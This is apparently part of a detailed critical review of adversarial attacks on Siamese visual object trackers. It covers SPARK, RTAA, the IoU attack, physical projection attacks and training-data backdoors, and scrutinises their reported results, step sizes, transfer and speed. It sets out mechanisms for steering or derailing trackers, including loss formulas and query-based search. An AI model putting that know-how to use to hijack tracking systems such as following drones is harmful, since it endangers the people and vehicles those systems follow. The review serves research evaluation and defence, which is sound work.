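The AlexNet results on OTB100 and VOT2018 are identical in the two versions, although the stated step size changed. Perhaps Guo and colleagues reran the attack only on the deeper networks and kept the old AlexNet figures. If so, steering the tracker along a path was clearly harder than causing drift in every result obtained with the larger steps, but only on LaSOT among the later results. The step size would then explain the pattern better than the network or dataset. This is an inference from the matching numbers, and the paper doesn't discuss it.

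Step size could plausibly affect the difference in MAP between the targeted and untargeted attacks. SPARK takes the same number of equally large steps in both, so any difference comes from how often successive steps cancel out. With large steps, an untargeted search may quickly find a perturbation that works and then move back and forth around it, with most steps cancelling. A targeted search has to keep revising its perturbation because the prescribed position moves. With small steps, both searches may run out of iterations before they find a perturbation that works, and both perturbations would then grow at a similar rate.

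The baselines fit this account. On AlexNet and OTB100, BIM's average change was 2.14 for paths and 2.17 for drift, while MI-FGSM's was smaller for paths (3.18 against 3.70). Both attacks start afresh in every frame and take a fixed number of steps, so a harder task lowers their success rate but has little effect on the size of the perturbation.

So MAP alone is a poor measure of how much harder it is to steer a tracker than to make it drift. For ResNet-50 on VOT2018, for example, the two attacks had the same MAP, and the drift attack removed 75% of the precision while the path attack succeeded in 39.5% of frames.

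### Two results for the same attack

How much more average change steering needed than drift with AlexNet on OTB100 also depends on which of the two published results for the targeted attack is right, 74.6% at a MAP of 1.36 or 78.9% at 1.04. If the second is right, steering and drift needed the same average change on OTB100, and among the AlexNet results, steering needed much more than drift only on VOT2018.

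FGSM's figures strengthen the suspicion that someone copied the second pair from the results for drift. In the main results, FGSM has a path success of 7.9% and a precision drop of 8.0%. The comparison with less frequent attacks, where the second pair appears, lists FGSM's path success as 8.0%, the same as that precision drop. Two independent runs with random paths could easily differ by a few points, but it would be a strange coincidence for the targeted runs to match the untargeted ones this closely in two columns.

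The memory plot still supports the second pair, and Guo and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. The earlier version doesn't resolve it either, because both success rates appear in its text. The figures from the main results seem safer to use, since a copying error would explain the other pair.

### SPARK's lead over the other attacks

Here are all six attacks on the AlexNet tracker and OTB100:

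| Attack | Precision drop (points) | MAP for drift | Path success | MAP for path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.0 | 1.24 | 7.9% | 1.24 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 25.9 | 0.21 | 16.0% | 0.27 |
| C&W | 54.2 | 1.31 | 25.7% | 1.27 |
| MI-FGSM | 68.4 | 3.70 | 41.8% | 3.18 |
| BIM | 72.1 | 2.17 | 38.8% | 2.14 |
| SPARK | 78.9 | 1.04 | 74.6% | 1.36 |

SPARK leads BIM by 6.8 points for drift and 35.8 points for chosen paths. Its lead is larger for paths in all eight combinations of network and dataset, though with ResNet-50 on OTB100 it is only 6.7 points for paths and 2.8 for drift.

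The main reason is probably that drift is often permanent. Once the object is outside the search region, the tracker stays lost even if the attack fails on every later frame. If an attack had a 2% chance per frame of pushing the box away for good, it would take roughly 50 frames on average to do so. An average OTB100 video has about 590 frames, so the tracker would spend about 92% of the video off the object. A fairly weak attack can therefore look very effective when the only aim is drift.

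A targeted attack has to succeed in every frame, and one failure can spoil several frames after it. In the first example, the object is 60 by 40 pixels and the peak can move about 50 pixels in one frame. If the tracker returns to the object while the false path is 150 pixels away, the attacker needs at least three successful frames to bring the box back to the path, which keeps moving in the meantime. BIM has to do this with two steps from an unaltered picture, while SPARK still has most of a working perturbation from the previous frame.

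BIM's other result on this tracker fits the explanation. It reached 69.6% path success with ten iterations on every frame, but only 38.8% with the reduced schedule. The reduced schedule still lowered precision by 72.1 points. Two iterations per frame are apparently enough to make the tracker lose the object at some point, but too few to keep it on a chosen path.

Drift also leaves SPARK less room to improve on BIM. BIM already removes 72.1 of the 85.3 points available, so no attack could beat it by more than 13.2. The two attacks can also be compared by the share of frames in which they fail. For drift, the tracker stays on its object in 13.2% of frames under BIM and 6.4% under SPARK, a reduction of about half. For paths, the share of missed frames falls from 61.2% to 25.4%, a reduction of 58%. By this measure, SPARK's advantage is only slightly greater for paths. Across all eight combinations,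 SPARK removes a larger proportion of BIM's failures for paths in four cases and for drift in the other four. Guo and colleagues say that SPARK's advantage is more significant for targeted attacks, which is true in percentage points but not consistently true as a proportion of BIM's failures.

Comparing SPARK with BIM on the deeper networks has another problem, since SPARK's average change there is larger than BIM's, by more than half on OTB100. MI-FGSM makes a better comparison. On MobileNetV2 and OTB100, SPARK and MI-FGSM differ by only 3% in average change, and SPARK leads by 11.8 points for drift and 17.9 for paths. On ResNet-50 and OTB100, where their average changes are again almost equal, MI-FGSM leads by 2.1 points for drift, but SPARK leads by 5.0 for paths. SPARK's advantage is clearer on VOT2018, where it beats MI-FGSM on both deeper networks and both tasks with about 30% less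 average change.

SPARK's perturbations are not always the smallest, either. Guo and colleagues say that its perturbations against AlexNet are less perceptible than those of FGSM, BIM, MI-FGSM and C&W on every dataset. Their figures support this for drift, but not for paths on OTB100 and VOT2018, where FGSM and C&W both have a lower MAP. Those two attacks are also far less successful at steering the tracker, with C&W at 25.7% on each dataset, so SPARK still achieves much more for the size of its pixel changes.

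In one video, Guo and colleagues chose a false path that spirals around the object most of the time. This is difficult because the real object stays inside the search region and competes strongly with the false position. SPARK kept the tracker's boxes on the spiral, while under BIM's attack the tracker kept drawing tight boxes around the object.

### Successes that require no steering

Some frames count as path successes even if the attack does nothing, because the false path presumably starts at or near the object. For the first few frames, a tracker that follows its object correctly will also be within 20 pixels of the path.

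FGSM's results give a rough idea of how many such frames there are. FGSM lowers the trackers' precision on OTB100 by only 4.5 to 8.0 points, yet its path success is between 7.7% and 7.9% on all three backbones. When Guo and colleagues attacked each backbone with perturbations made for the other two, path success was between 6.2% and 6.7% in all six cases. So probably 6% to 8% of OTB100 frames count as path successes without effective steering. On the other datasets, FGSM's path success ranges from 2.9% to 4.7%.

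A rough calculation gives a rate of the same order. Assume that the object stands still, that the path starts at its centre, and that each step has a random direction and a whole-number length from 1 to 10 pixels. The typical distance from the object then grows as 6.2 times the square root of the number of steps n, and the chance of being within 20 pixels is about

1 − exp(−10.4/n).

This is 65% after 10 steps, 10% after 100 and less than 2% after 590. The average over a 590-frame video is about 8%. The close agreement with FGSM is partly luck. For VOT2018, whose videos average 350 frames, the same formula gives 12%, but FGSM scored 4.3% or less. Real objects move, and many will be away from the path sooner than a stationary object would be.

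The random direction of the steps is also an assumption, as the paper gives only their range. It can't be far wrong, because if the offsets always pointed the same way, a path would travel more than 3,000 pixels in an average OTB100 video and leave the picture long before the end. With random directions, it ends about 150 pixels from its start. Most of SPARK's successes on AlexNet must therefore be real steering, well away from a still object.

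Subtracting the frames that would count as successes without an attack changes little for AlexNet on OTB100. If those make up 7.9% of frames, SPARK still succeeded in 72% of the rest. On ResNet-50, the same correction lowers SPARK's success rate from 23.8% to about 17%, and C&W's 10.0% is barely distinguishable from no steering. An exact correction would need the unattacked tracker's path success rate, which Guo and colleagues could easily have measured but don't report.

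### The fixed tolerance and the size of the object

The 20-pixel limit is the same for every object, so an object's size affects the two attacks in opposite ways. SiamFC's cropping rule enlarges an object of 20 by 20 pixels about 3.2 times in the search region. The 20-pixel limit then becomes 63.5 pixels in the crop, almost the full 64 pixels that the peak can move in any one direction. If the false path runs through the middle of the crop, nearly any box the tracker could choose in that frame counts as a success. But for the attack to count as drift, the box has to move by more than the object's width.

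When the object is 200 by 200 pixels, the crop is a scaled-down copy, so the tolerance shrinks to 6.4 pixels in the crop, less than the distance between neighbouring cells of the response map. Steering then requires great accuracy, while drift requires a shift of just over a tenth of the object's width.

A dataset with many small objects should therefore favour path success over precision drop. This may be why the two are so close on UAV123, where the camera is on a drone and objects often look small. Guo and colleagues don't break the results down by object size, so this explanation is untested. Nakka and Salzmann use the same 20-pixel limit for their targeted attacks on short videos, so their results call for the same caution.

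OTB100 labels its videos with eleven kinds of difficulty, such as occlusion, motion blur and fast motion, and Guo and colleagues compared the attacks on each group separately. SPARK was far ahead of the baselines for both drift and paths in every group except low resolution, where BIM, MI-FGSM, C&W and the method of Wei and colleagues all did much better than usual. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because low-resolution frames contain little information, so the network's features separate the object less clearly from its surroundings. For paths, the generous tolerance around small objects could also help the baselines. That tolerance can't account for the drift results, because a small object makes the attacker's task harder there, but the small search region around such an object might. For the 20-pixel object, the region extends only about 40 pixels from its centre, so the box doesn't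 have to slide far before the object is entirely outside the region.

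## What SPARK has to know and how fast it has to run

SPARK's results so far assume an attacker with unusually good access. As Guo and colleagues set it up, the attack needs four things:

- the tracker's network with its weights, to compute gradients
- the template that the tracker cropped from the first frame
- the box that the tracker reported in the previous frame, because it determines the next search region
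- write access to every frame before the tracker reads it

The last requirement is strict because SPARK, as described, computes its perturbation on the resized crop and adds it there, but the tracker makes that crop internally. For an object of 20 by 20 pixels, the search region covers about 80 by 80 pixels of the frame, which hold 19,200 colour values, while the enlarged crop has 195,075. An attacker who can edit only the frame can change about a tenth as many values, and the tracker's resizing smooths out fine detail. The problem should be smaller for large objects, because the tracker shrinks their search regions to make the crop.

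### Without the template or the tracker's outputs

Guo and colleagues tested SPARK against the AlexNet version of SiamRPN++ on OTB100, withholding only the template in one test and only the tracker's outputs in the other.

| What the attacker lacks | Precision drop (points) | Path success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.9 | 74.6% |
| The template | 71.0 | 50.6% |
| The tracker's outputs | 67.7 | 46.2% |

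Without the template, the drift attack lost 10% of its effect and the path attack 32%. Without the outputs, the losses were 14% and 38%, respectively. Guo and colleagues describe both drift results as slightly lower than the original and don't comment on the path attack's much larger losses.

To replace the template, they ran SSD, a standard object detector, on the first frame and chose the detected object nearest the centre. They reason that people usually start a tracker when the object is in the middle of the camera's view. But a detector only finds the kinds of object it was trained on, and it may box a whole person when the tracker is following a face. They don't report how often the guess was right.

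We can roughly estimate how much a wrong guess weakens the attack. Suppose that SPARK works as well as usual when the guess is right, and that a wrong guess leaves only the 7.9% path success that FGSM gets with almost no steering. A path success of 50.6% then means that the guess was right for about 64% of frames, and the drift result of 71.0 requires precision to have dropped by about 57 points on the rest. Real guesses won't all be simply right or wrong, but on these assumptions a wrong template prevents nearly all steering and still lets the attacker cause plenty of drift.

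This is plausible because the two attacks depend on the template in different ways. To cause drift, it helps to lower the real object's score or raise any other score, and the attacker doesn't have to know which candidate will win. To steer the tracker along a path, the attacker has to make the chosen position match the tracker's own template better than everything else in the crop. An attacker using the wrong template makes that position look like the wrong object.

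In the test without outputs, the attacker runs a separate tracker, computes the perturbation on that tracker's search region and spreads it to the whole frame. It's odd that this weakens the attack, because an exact copy of the original tracker would report the same boxes if it started from the same box and received the same altered frames. The loss most likely comes from spreading the perturbation from the search region to the frame. The copy may have received the perturbation in full detail while the real tracker received a resized version, so their boxes would gradually diverge. If so, 46.2% is a better estimate than 74.6% of how well SPARK can steer a tracker when the attacker can edit the video but can't access the running program.

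When the real tracker and the attacker's copy separate, it is a bigger problem for a path attack than for a drift attack. In a path attack, the attacker has to notice when the real box falls behind the false path and bring it back, but can't detect the lag from a copy that is still on the path. If the real box has wandered somewhere unexpected, a drift attack has probably already succeeded.

Guo and colleagues didn't test an attacker who lacks both the template and the outputs. In both tests, the attacker also seems to have had the tracker's own network, which matters most.

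### Perturbations made for another network

Guo and colleagues computed perturbations on each of the three SiamRPN++ versions and applied them to the other two. The transferred perturbations lowered precision on OTB100 by 2.0 to 16.1 points, but path success stayed at 6% to 7% in all six combinations, the same as without effective steering.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced which perturbations. The table's header labels the columns as the source, but the text describes the rows as the source. The largest drop, 16.1 points, therefore comes from ResNet-50's perturbations on the MobileNetV2 tracker according to the text, but from MobileNetV2's perturbations on the ResNet-50 tracker according to the header.

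Guo and colleagues call the 16.1-point drop a huge degradation and conclude that perturbations transfer between models. That conclusion seems generous, because the other five drops are between 2.0 and 7.5 points, about as much as FGSM achieves with a single step on the attacked tracker's own network. The path attacks show no sign of transfer. Guo and colleagues suggest that two iterations per frame may be too few for a path attack to transfer, but more iterations might equally fit the perturbation more closely to the network it came from. The three trackers also share an overall design and differ mainly in their backbones, so this should be a fairly easy test of transfer. Some drift attacks don't need the network because they query the tracker repeatedly on each frame.

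SPARK lowered SiamDW's precision by 58.1 to 74.2 points. Drops that large almost certainly mean that Guo and colleagues computed the gradients on SiamDW itself, so the results show that SPARK works on another design when the attacker has the network, not that the attack transfers. They also weaken the idea that depth protects a tracker, because SiamDW's networks are deeper than AlexNet too.

The supplement covers a more distant kind of tracker, the correlation-filter tracker, which learns a filter that responds strongly to the object. Many of these trackers describe the image with hand-designed features, such as edge directions, instead of a trained network. This makes gradients hard to obtain, so Guo and colleagues reused perturbations computed on the AlexNet version of SiamRPN++. Five trackers lost between 0.2 and 3.3 points of precision. KCF, which uses edge directions and started at 69.2%,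 lost the most. ECO, the most accurate of the five at 89.6%, lost 0.9 points even though its features come from a neural network.

Guo and colleagues also count this as transfer, and they infer that edge features are the easiest to attack. But they don't report the effect of random noise of the same size, which might plausibly account for a loss of one or two points. The inference about features depends largely on KCF, which also differs from the other trackers in design. They give no path success rates for this group.

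### Attack time per frame

At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. The supplement reports these times and speeds on OTB100, and the last column gives the attack's speed when it computes every perturbation on the AlexNet version:

| Backbone | Tracking time | Attack time | Attack speed | Speed with AlexNet perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 9.3 ms | 41.4 ms | 24.3 fps | 24.3 fps |
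| MobileNetV2 | 37.6 ms | 126.9 ms | 8.0 fps | 23.1 fps |
| ResNet-50 | 42.1 ms | 156.3 ms | 6.4 fps | 22.7 fps |

SPARK is too slow for live video on all three backbones, though it comes close on AlexNet. Guo and colleagues call this speed near real time. At the main paper's 62.1 ms per frame, SPARK would run at only about 16 frames per second.

They also argue that the slower attacks on the larger networks matter less because those trackers are slow too. But the attack still takes more than three times as long as the tracking, and the tracking times are doubtful because they don't match the speeds in the supplement. For MobileNetV2, 37.6 ms per frame corresponds to 26.6 frames per second, but the supplement lists 15.3. For ResNet-50, 42.1 ms corresponds to 23.8, but the supplement lists 16.8. Even at the lower listed speeds, the attack can't keep up with either tracker.

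Frames that use ten iterations instead of two also take longer than the averages. If time is proportional to the number of iterations, a ten-iteration frame takes the AlexNet attack about 184 ms, during which five more frames arrive, and takes the ResNet-50 attack about 0.7 seconds. A camera running at a steady 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms between every two frames, including the 29th and 30th, where Guo and colleagues say an interval of 30 makes use of a potential delay.

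These delays don't affect the reported success rates, because a recorded video can be paused until each perturbation is ready. With a live camera, an attacker working at the AlexNet speed would need about 74.5 seconds to process one minute of video. The tracker would receive the last frame more than 14 seconds late, unless the attacker let some frames through without a new correction. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how much skipping frames would reduce the attack's success rate.

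Faster hardware could solve the problem, since the camera's frame rate stays the same. To average 33 ms per frame, the AlexNet attack would have to run about 1.2 times as fast, and the ResNet-50 attack about 4.7 times as fast. To keep up on the ten-iteration frames as well, the AlexNet attack would have to run about 5.5 times as fast or spread that work over several frames.

The supplement proposes a different remedy: computing the perturbations on the light AlexNet version, whichever tracker is under attack. This brings the attack back to about 23 frames per second. Guo and colleagues justify it by citing transfer between models, but the transfer results are the best argument against it. The next table gives the precision drop in points, then path success, for the two heavier trackers under each reading of the disputed table.

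| Tracker under attack | Perturbations from its own network | From AlexNet, according to the text | From AlexNet, according to the header |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 54.1; 51.4% | 6.7; 6.2% | 3.5; 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.8; 23.8% | 2.0; 6.7% | 7.5; 6.2% |

The ResNet-50 tracker suffers at most a quarter of the original drop, and in every case the attack no longer steers the tracker. An attacker who knows the network is too slow for these trackers. One who uses the light network instead gets close to the necessary speed, but the attack then has almost no effect.

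### Steering a tracker without editing its frames

Few attackers can edit the video between a camera and its tracker. Others have tried to control trackers by changing the scene in front of the camera or the tracker's training data.

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that projects light patterns onto nearby surfaces. The attacker chooses the final position and size of the tracker's box but has no access to the victim's camera. Instead, the attacker uses a second camera with a similar view and an open-source Siamese tracker as substitutes for the victim's camera and tracker.

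They count an attack as a success if the box leaves its original region completely or, when the aim is to move the box into the victim's way, if it reaches the horizontal centre of the image. This is much easier than following a path in every frame, so the success rates aren't comparable with SPARK's. In the real-world tests, patterns prepared in advance succeeded 89% of the time on average, and patterns generated during the drive 80.8%. The samples were small, with only 22 attacks using patterns generated during the drive, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. For example, the success rate for one group of six attacks is given as 88.3%, but five successes would give 83.3%.

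The attack was also slow, producing about 2.5 new patterns per second on a laptop, whereas SPARK would need 30. That speed was often sufficient because the box had to reach its destination only once, which took 10 to 100 frames in most attacks, both on recorded video and in the real world.

In Muller and colleagues' study, patterns made for one of the three trackers usually worked on the other two. SPARK's perturbations failed this kind of test, but Muller and colleagues' trackers all use AlexNet or a variant of it, so the attacker's network was similar to the target's. Their pixel changes were also larger than SPARK's. In tests on recorded video, where the team could measure them, the changes were around 14 on the 0 to 255 scale, although the paper calls this figure both a maximum and an average.

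The attack would need a much stronger projector in daylight, and open fields have few surfaces to project onto. Ambient light, such as the leading car's tail lights, washed out the pattern in half of the failures with prepared patterns. A car that also carried LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, would still detect the real object in its original place.

Attackers have a particular reason to want control of a drone's tracker, rather than just to make it lose the object, because the operator can simply select the object again, as *FlyTrap* (2025) points out. A following drone moves to keep the object's box centred and at its original size. The physical attack in *FlyTrap* interferes with this distance control and draws the drone closer. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to shake the camera's stabilising mount until the tracker switches to a different object.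 If the attacker controls that object's movements, the tracker would then follow a route the attacker chose, without any false pixels in the video.

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the tracker's training before it is in use, so that it works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. Many of these attacks aim only to make the tracker lose its object. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) reports one that needs the trigger to appear in only one or a few frames, and tests it digitally and in the real world. *BadTrack* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that altering a small part of the training data can be enough. *TSBA* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that puts triggers on both the object and part of the background, and reports that it badly degrades Siamese trackers, transformer-based trackers and trackers that use information from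 several frames.

Gu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking*, went further and tried to control the box's path and size. In one version, the tracker learns from the training labels to treat the trigger as the object, so the box should follow the trigger. The attacker must influence the training data beforehand and have a way to put the trigger in view, but needs no gradients, template or reported boxes while the tracker is running.

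The experiments tested movement at four settings, from 0.1 to 0.4, and measured a slope that apparently describes how fast the box moved. For the tracker SiamFC++ on OTB100, one version of the attack gave slopes of 0.091, 0.181, 0.257 and 0.324, compared with about 0.03 for a clean tracker. The box therefore moved at nearly the requested rate at the lower settings but fell short at the higher ones. With SiamRPN++, the result depended much more on how the training data was altered. One method gave slopes of 0.078 to 0.288, while another stayed near 0.05 at every setting.

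A slope can be right even when the box is in the wrong place. Gu and colleagues also report overlap, presumably with the box the attacker wanted, for attacks that moved and enlarged the box at the same time. On OTB100, the best method raised the overlap from 0.324 to 0.803 for SiamFC++, but only from 0.300 to 0.430 for SiamRPN++.

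## Two drift attacks that start from the last frame's perturbation

Guo and colleagues never ran SPARK without its stored increments, so their results don't show how much reusing old perturbations helps. A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tested this on two simpler attacks, RTAA and the IoU attack, which pass a single perturbation from each frame to the next and aim only to make the tracker drift. RTAA computes gradients through the tracker's network, while the IoU attack uses only the boxes the tracker outputs.

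### False labels for every candidate

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, built RTAA from the tracker's training loss, a number that is low when the network's outputs match the correct labels. The attack computes the loss of each branch twice, once with correct labels and once with false ones, and adds up the differences:

L = Σ { [C(correct) − C(false)] + λ [R(correct) − R(false)] }.

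The sum runs over the candidate boxes, C is the classification loss, R is the regression loss and λ is a fixed weight.

The attacker has no annotations for later frames, so it takes the "correct" labels from the box the tracker reported in the previous frame. It labels candidates that overlap this box enough as object and those that overlap it little as background. The false class labels swap these two. For the regression branch, the false label is the same box shifted by a random distance and rescaled by a random factor.

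Suppose the network gives a candidate on the object a 0.95 probability of being the object, and C is the standard cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the label's probability. The correct label then gives a loss of 0.05 and the false label a loss of 3.00, a difference of about −2.9. If the attack lowers the probability to 0.05, the difference becomes +2.9. The attacker therefore has to raise L. The paper describes minimising L, but its update formula adds the sign of the gradient, which raises L, so only the wording seems to be wrong.

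With cross-entropy, this difference is the candidate's raw background score minus its raw object score. RTAA therefore keeps trying to shift the scores of every labelled candidate, even after the network has changed its classification. SPARK targets only two candidates at a time, the original box and its strongest alternative.

SPARK also doesn't attack the regression branch. When Jia and colleagues attacked the two branches separately, the regression attack did more damage than the classification attack, and attacking both together did the most. A likely reason is that an error in the box's size also gives the next crop the wrong scale.

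RTAA takes its labels from the last reported box. Once that box has left the object, RTAA labels the object as background if it is still inside the search region and tries to raise its score, which could bring the tracker back. RTAA's results suggest that this rarely happens. SPARK avoids the problem by first running the tracker on the clean crop to find out which candidate would win.

### How RTAA carries its perturbation over

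In each frame, RTAA takes M steps, each of which raises or lowers each pixel value by 10/M, so the steps of one frame can change a value by at most 10. From the second attacked frame onwards, it first adds the previous frame's perturbation to the new search region.

Jia and colleagues give 10 as the maximum change per pixel value, but their algorithm doesn't enforce this limit on the carried perturbation. If each frame inherits the whole perturbation and adds up to 10 more, a value could change by 50 after five attacked frames. But their formula computes the carried part by subtracting the previous frame's starting image from its final image. If that starting image already contained an inherited perturbation, only the previous frame's own steps carry over, and the total can't exceed 20. An implementation would need to clip the sum to stay within 10 under either reading.

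Jia and colleagues tested RTAA on OTB100 with and without starting from the last frame's perturbation, and found that it did more damage when it did. They show the result only as a plot. If the inherited perturbation was added on top of the 10 allowed in each frame, the stronger version also had a higher limit, and we can't tell from the plot whether the extra damage came from the better starting point or the larger change. SPARK's memory test has the same weakness.

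### RTAA's results

The attacked tracker was DaSiamRPN, a version of SiamRPN designed to cope better with objects that resemble the tracked one. The next table combines the paper's figures with results that Jia and colleagues published with their code. The average overlap is the area under OTB100's success curve, which is close to the mean IoU over all frames.

| Measure | No attack | Random noise | RTAA |
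|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100, average overlap | 0.655 | 0.586 | 0.050 |
| OTB100, precision | 88.6% | 79.9% | 5.0% |
| UAV123, precision | 79.1% | 76.9% | 4.5% |
| VOT2018, EAO | 0.380 | 0.223 | 0.097 |
| VOT2018, failures per 100 frames | 0.272 | 0.529 | 1.447 |

RTAA removed about 94% of the tracker's precision on both OTB100 and UAV123. SPARK's best results are similar on OTB100 (92% with AlexNet) but much weaker on UAV123 (57%). However, the trackers and perturbations differ. SPARK's MAP was about 1, while RTAA's steps alone can change a pixel value by 10 in a single frame. Jia and colleagues don't report a MAP for RTAA.

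Testing random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbations is a useful check that Guo and colleagues left out. The noise did little harm on OTB100. On VOT2018 it accounts for 55% of the drop in EAO, so the attack's choice of direction seems to account for less than half. But noise accounts for only 22% of the additional failures. EAO falls fastest with the first few extra failures, so it overstates the harm from a mild disturbance.

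In *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Jia, Ma and colleagues later ran RTAA on the ResNet version of SiamRPN++, the tracker that resisted SPARK best. RTAA reduced its precision on OTB100 from 90.5% to 3.3% and its EAO on VOT2018 from 0.415 to 0.082. When they ran SPARK on the same tracker, precision fell by 33.3 points, close to the 29.8 that Guo and colleagues had reported.

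RTAA's large lead doesn't show that it carries perturbations from frame to frame better than SPARK does. RTAA also attacks the regression branch, and its pixel changes are probably much larger. With larger steps, SPARK lowered this tracker's score by 70.1 points, so step size alone could explain much of the gap.

RTAA was also far from real time. It processed 1.8 frames per second on OTB100, on hardware that ran the unattacked tracker at 75.3.

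The 2024 paper repeats the carry-over test on SiamRPN++, using OTB100 and UAV123. RTAA again did more damage when it started from the last frame's perturbation, but this result also appears only as a plot.

### An attack that sees only the boxes

*IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) needs no gradients. The attacker can submit altered versions of a frame to the tracker and see the resulting boxes, but has no access to the network or even its scores. The attack looks for a small amount of noise that moves the box away from where it would otherwise be.

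The attack first obtains the tracker's box on the clean frame. It also prepares an image with so much random noise that the tracker's box on it barely overlaps the clean box. This noisy image gives the attack a direction, because moving towards it tends to reduce the overlap, although going there in a straight line from the clean frame adds more noise than necessary.

The attack then repeats two moves:

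1. **A sideways step.** It generates several random variations of the current image, all equally far from the starting image and therefore equally noisy. It runs the tracker on each one and keeps the variation with the lowest overlap score.
2. **A step towards heavy noise.** It moves the chosen image slightly towards the very noisy one, and adjusts the length of the step so that the score falls without adding more noise than necessary.

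The sideways step searches for a better direction without changing the amount of noise, and the other step adds a little noise to make further progress. Ordinary random noise would almost never leave an image at exactly the same distance from the start, so a program presumably has to rescale each variation. The search ends when the score falls below a threshold or the noise reaches its maximum.

The score combines two overlaps:

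S = λ · IoU(B, B_t) + (1 − λ) · IoU(B, B_{t−1}),

where B is the box on the altered image, B_t the clean box in this frame and B_{t−1} the clean box in the previous one. The first overlap is the spatial score and the second the temporal score.

When the object barely moves, the two clean boxes are almost the same and the temporal score adds little. When the object moves, the temporal score makes some directions better for the attack than others. Take a box 60 pixels wide that has moved 6 pixels to the right since the last frame. Shifting it by 12 pixels in either direction gives a spatial score of 0.67. A shift to the left moves the box back towards its old position and gives a temporal score of 0.82, while a shift to the right gives 0.54. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.74 for the left shift and 0.60 for the right, so the attack gains more by pushing the box ahead of the object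 than by letting it lag behind.

To start its search on the next frame, the attack multiplies the perturbation it just found by a weight α and adds the result to the clean image.

The attack needed an average of 21.2 queries per frame against SiamRPN++. A live tracker processes each frame only once, so the attacker presumably needs a copy that can return to its earlier state after every query. This is less access than SPARK requires, but more than watching a tracker's output. Jia and colleagues later measured this tracker at 75.3 frames per second. At that speed, 21.2 queries would take about 280 ms, more than eight times the 33 ms available per frame in live video.

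### Results for SiamRPN++

On VOT2018, the IoU attack lowered the EAO of SiamRPN++ from 0.413 to 0.129, compared with 0.301 for random noise of the same size. The tracker failed 51 times on clean video, 78 times with random noise and 250 times under attack. The attack looks much weaker on OTB100, where it lowered precision from 90.5% to 64.4%, compared with 81.8% for random noise.

A simple model accounts for most of this difference. It assumes that on OTB100 the tracker is equally likely to lose its target in each frame and never recovers it. At the dataset's average video length of 590 frames, the clean precision of 90.5% then corresponds to one loss in about 2,900 frames. On VOT2018, the attack made failures 4.9 times as frequent. The same factor on OTB100 would mean one loss in about 590 frames and a precision of 63%, close to the measured 64.4%. The attack may therefore have been about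 equally strong on both datasets, with fewer difficult moments in OTB100 at which the tracker could fail.

RTAA doesn't fit this pattern. It made SiamRPN++ fail 7.2 times as often on VOT2018. From that increase, the model predicts a precision of 53% on OTB100, but the measured precision was 3.3%. On OTB100, the tracker lost its object completely after an average of only 34 frames. RTAA can evidently make the tracker lose an object in video it would normally handle well, while the IoU attack mostly seems to worsen tracking where it is already weak. The obvious explanation is that RTAA uses gradients and the IoU attack doesn't, though the sizes of their perturbations may also differ.

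Among attacks without access to the target tracker's network, the IoU attack was comparatively effective, lowering SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 by 26.1 points. SPARK's perturbations, computed on another tracker and transferred, lowered it by only 2.7 points.

In 2024, Jia and colleagues also made a transfer version of RTAA, which lowered the target tracker's score by 20.8 points without querying it. This version carries over perturbations from multiple earlier frames, weighting the previous frame's by δ, the one before it by δ², and so on. With δ = 0.5, a perturbation ten frames old would keep only 0.1% of its strength. This decay limits the total perturbation without a sudden reset like SPARK's. The lead over SPARK may still come more from the attack on the regression branch or the size of the perturbation than from the decaying weights.

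### Removing the carried perturbation

For the IoU attack, Jia and colleagues give numbers for what carry-over contributes. They removed either the carried perturbation or the temporal score and measured the EAO of SiamRPN++ again:

| Version | VOT2018 | VOT2016 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.413 | 0.461 |
| Random noise | 0.301 | 0.331 |
| Attack without the temporal score | 0.149 | 0.189 |
| Attack without carry-over | 0.134 | 0.190 |
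| Full attack | 0.129 | 0.183 |

Without carry-over, the attack kept about 98% of its effect on VOT2018 and 97% on VOT2016. The temporal score mattered more than carry-over on VOT2018 and about as much on VOT2016. Jia and colleagues conclude that carry-over improves the attack. The results were better with it on both datasets, but the search relies on random noise and they don't report repeated runs, so a difference of 0.005 could be chance. The difference was larger on two other trackers, DiMP and LTMU.

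This contribution is surprisingly small given SPARK's large lead over BIM, which starts afresh on every frame. One possible explanation is the stopping rule. BIM had only two iterations on most frames, so a poor starting point often meant a failed attack, whereas the IoU attack keeps searching until it reaches its overlap threshold or its noise limit. A better starting point may therefore mostly reduce the number of queries, but the removal test compares EAO without giving the number of queries for each version. The weight α could also matter, since a small value would leave little of the old perturbation to remove, but the paper doesn't state its value.

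The aim of the attack probably matters too. SPARK's lead over BIM was also small for drift and large only for chosen paths, so a small benefit in a drift test could still be a large one for steering.

The 2024 work also includes a more extreme form of reuse, a universal perturbation. Jia and colleagues trained it in advance on 100 videos and added the same image to every frame. It lowered SiamRPN++'s EAO on VOT2018 to 0.092, close to RTAA's 0.082, but precision on OTB100 was still 53.0%, compared with 3.3% under RTAA. The tracker took 316 frames on average to lose the target completely, compared with 34 under RTAA. Adding the fixed image barely slowed the tracker, which still ran at 74.1 frames per second.

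This weakens Guo and colleagues' argument that universal perturbations are often ineffective against trackers. In the IoU attack's tests, a universal perturbation designed for image classification lowered the same tracker's precision by only 4.0 points. The one trained on a tracker's own losses lowered it by 37.5 points. Drift evidently doesn't always require a perturbation made for the object or the frame, although the loss on OTB100 came much sooner when the perturbation was adapted to each frame.

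### Storage, limits and direction compared with SPARK

The three attacks reuse earlier work in different ways:

| | SPARK | RTAA | IoU attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for the next frame | All increments of the current round | The last frame's perturbation | The last frame's perturbation, with weight α |
| Reset | Every 30 frames | None described | None described |
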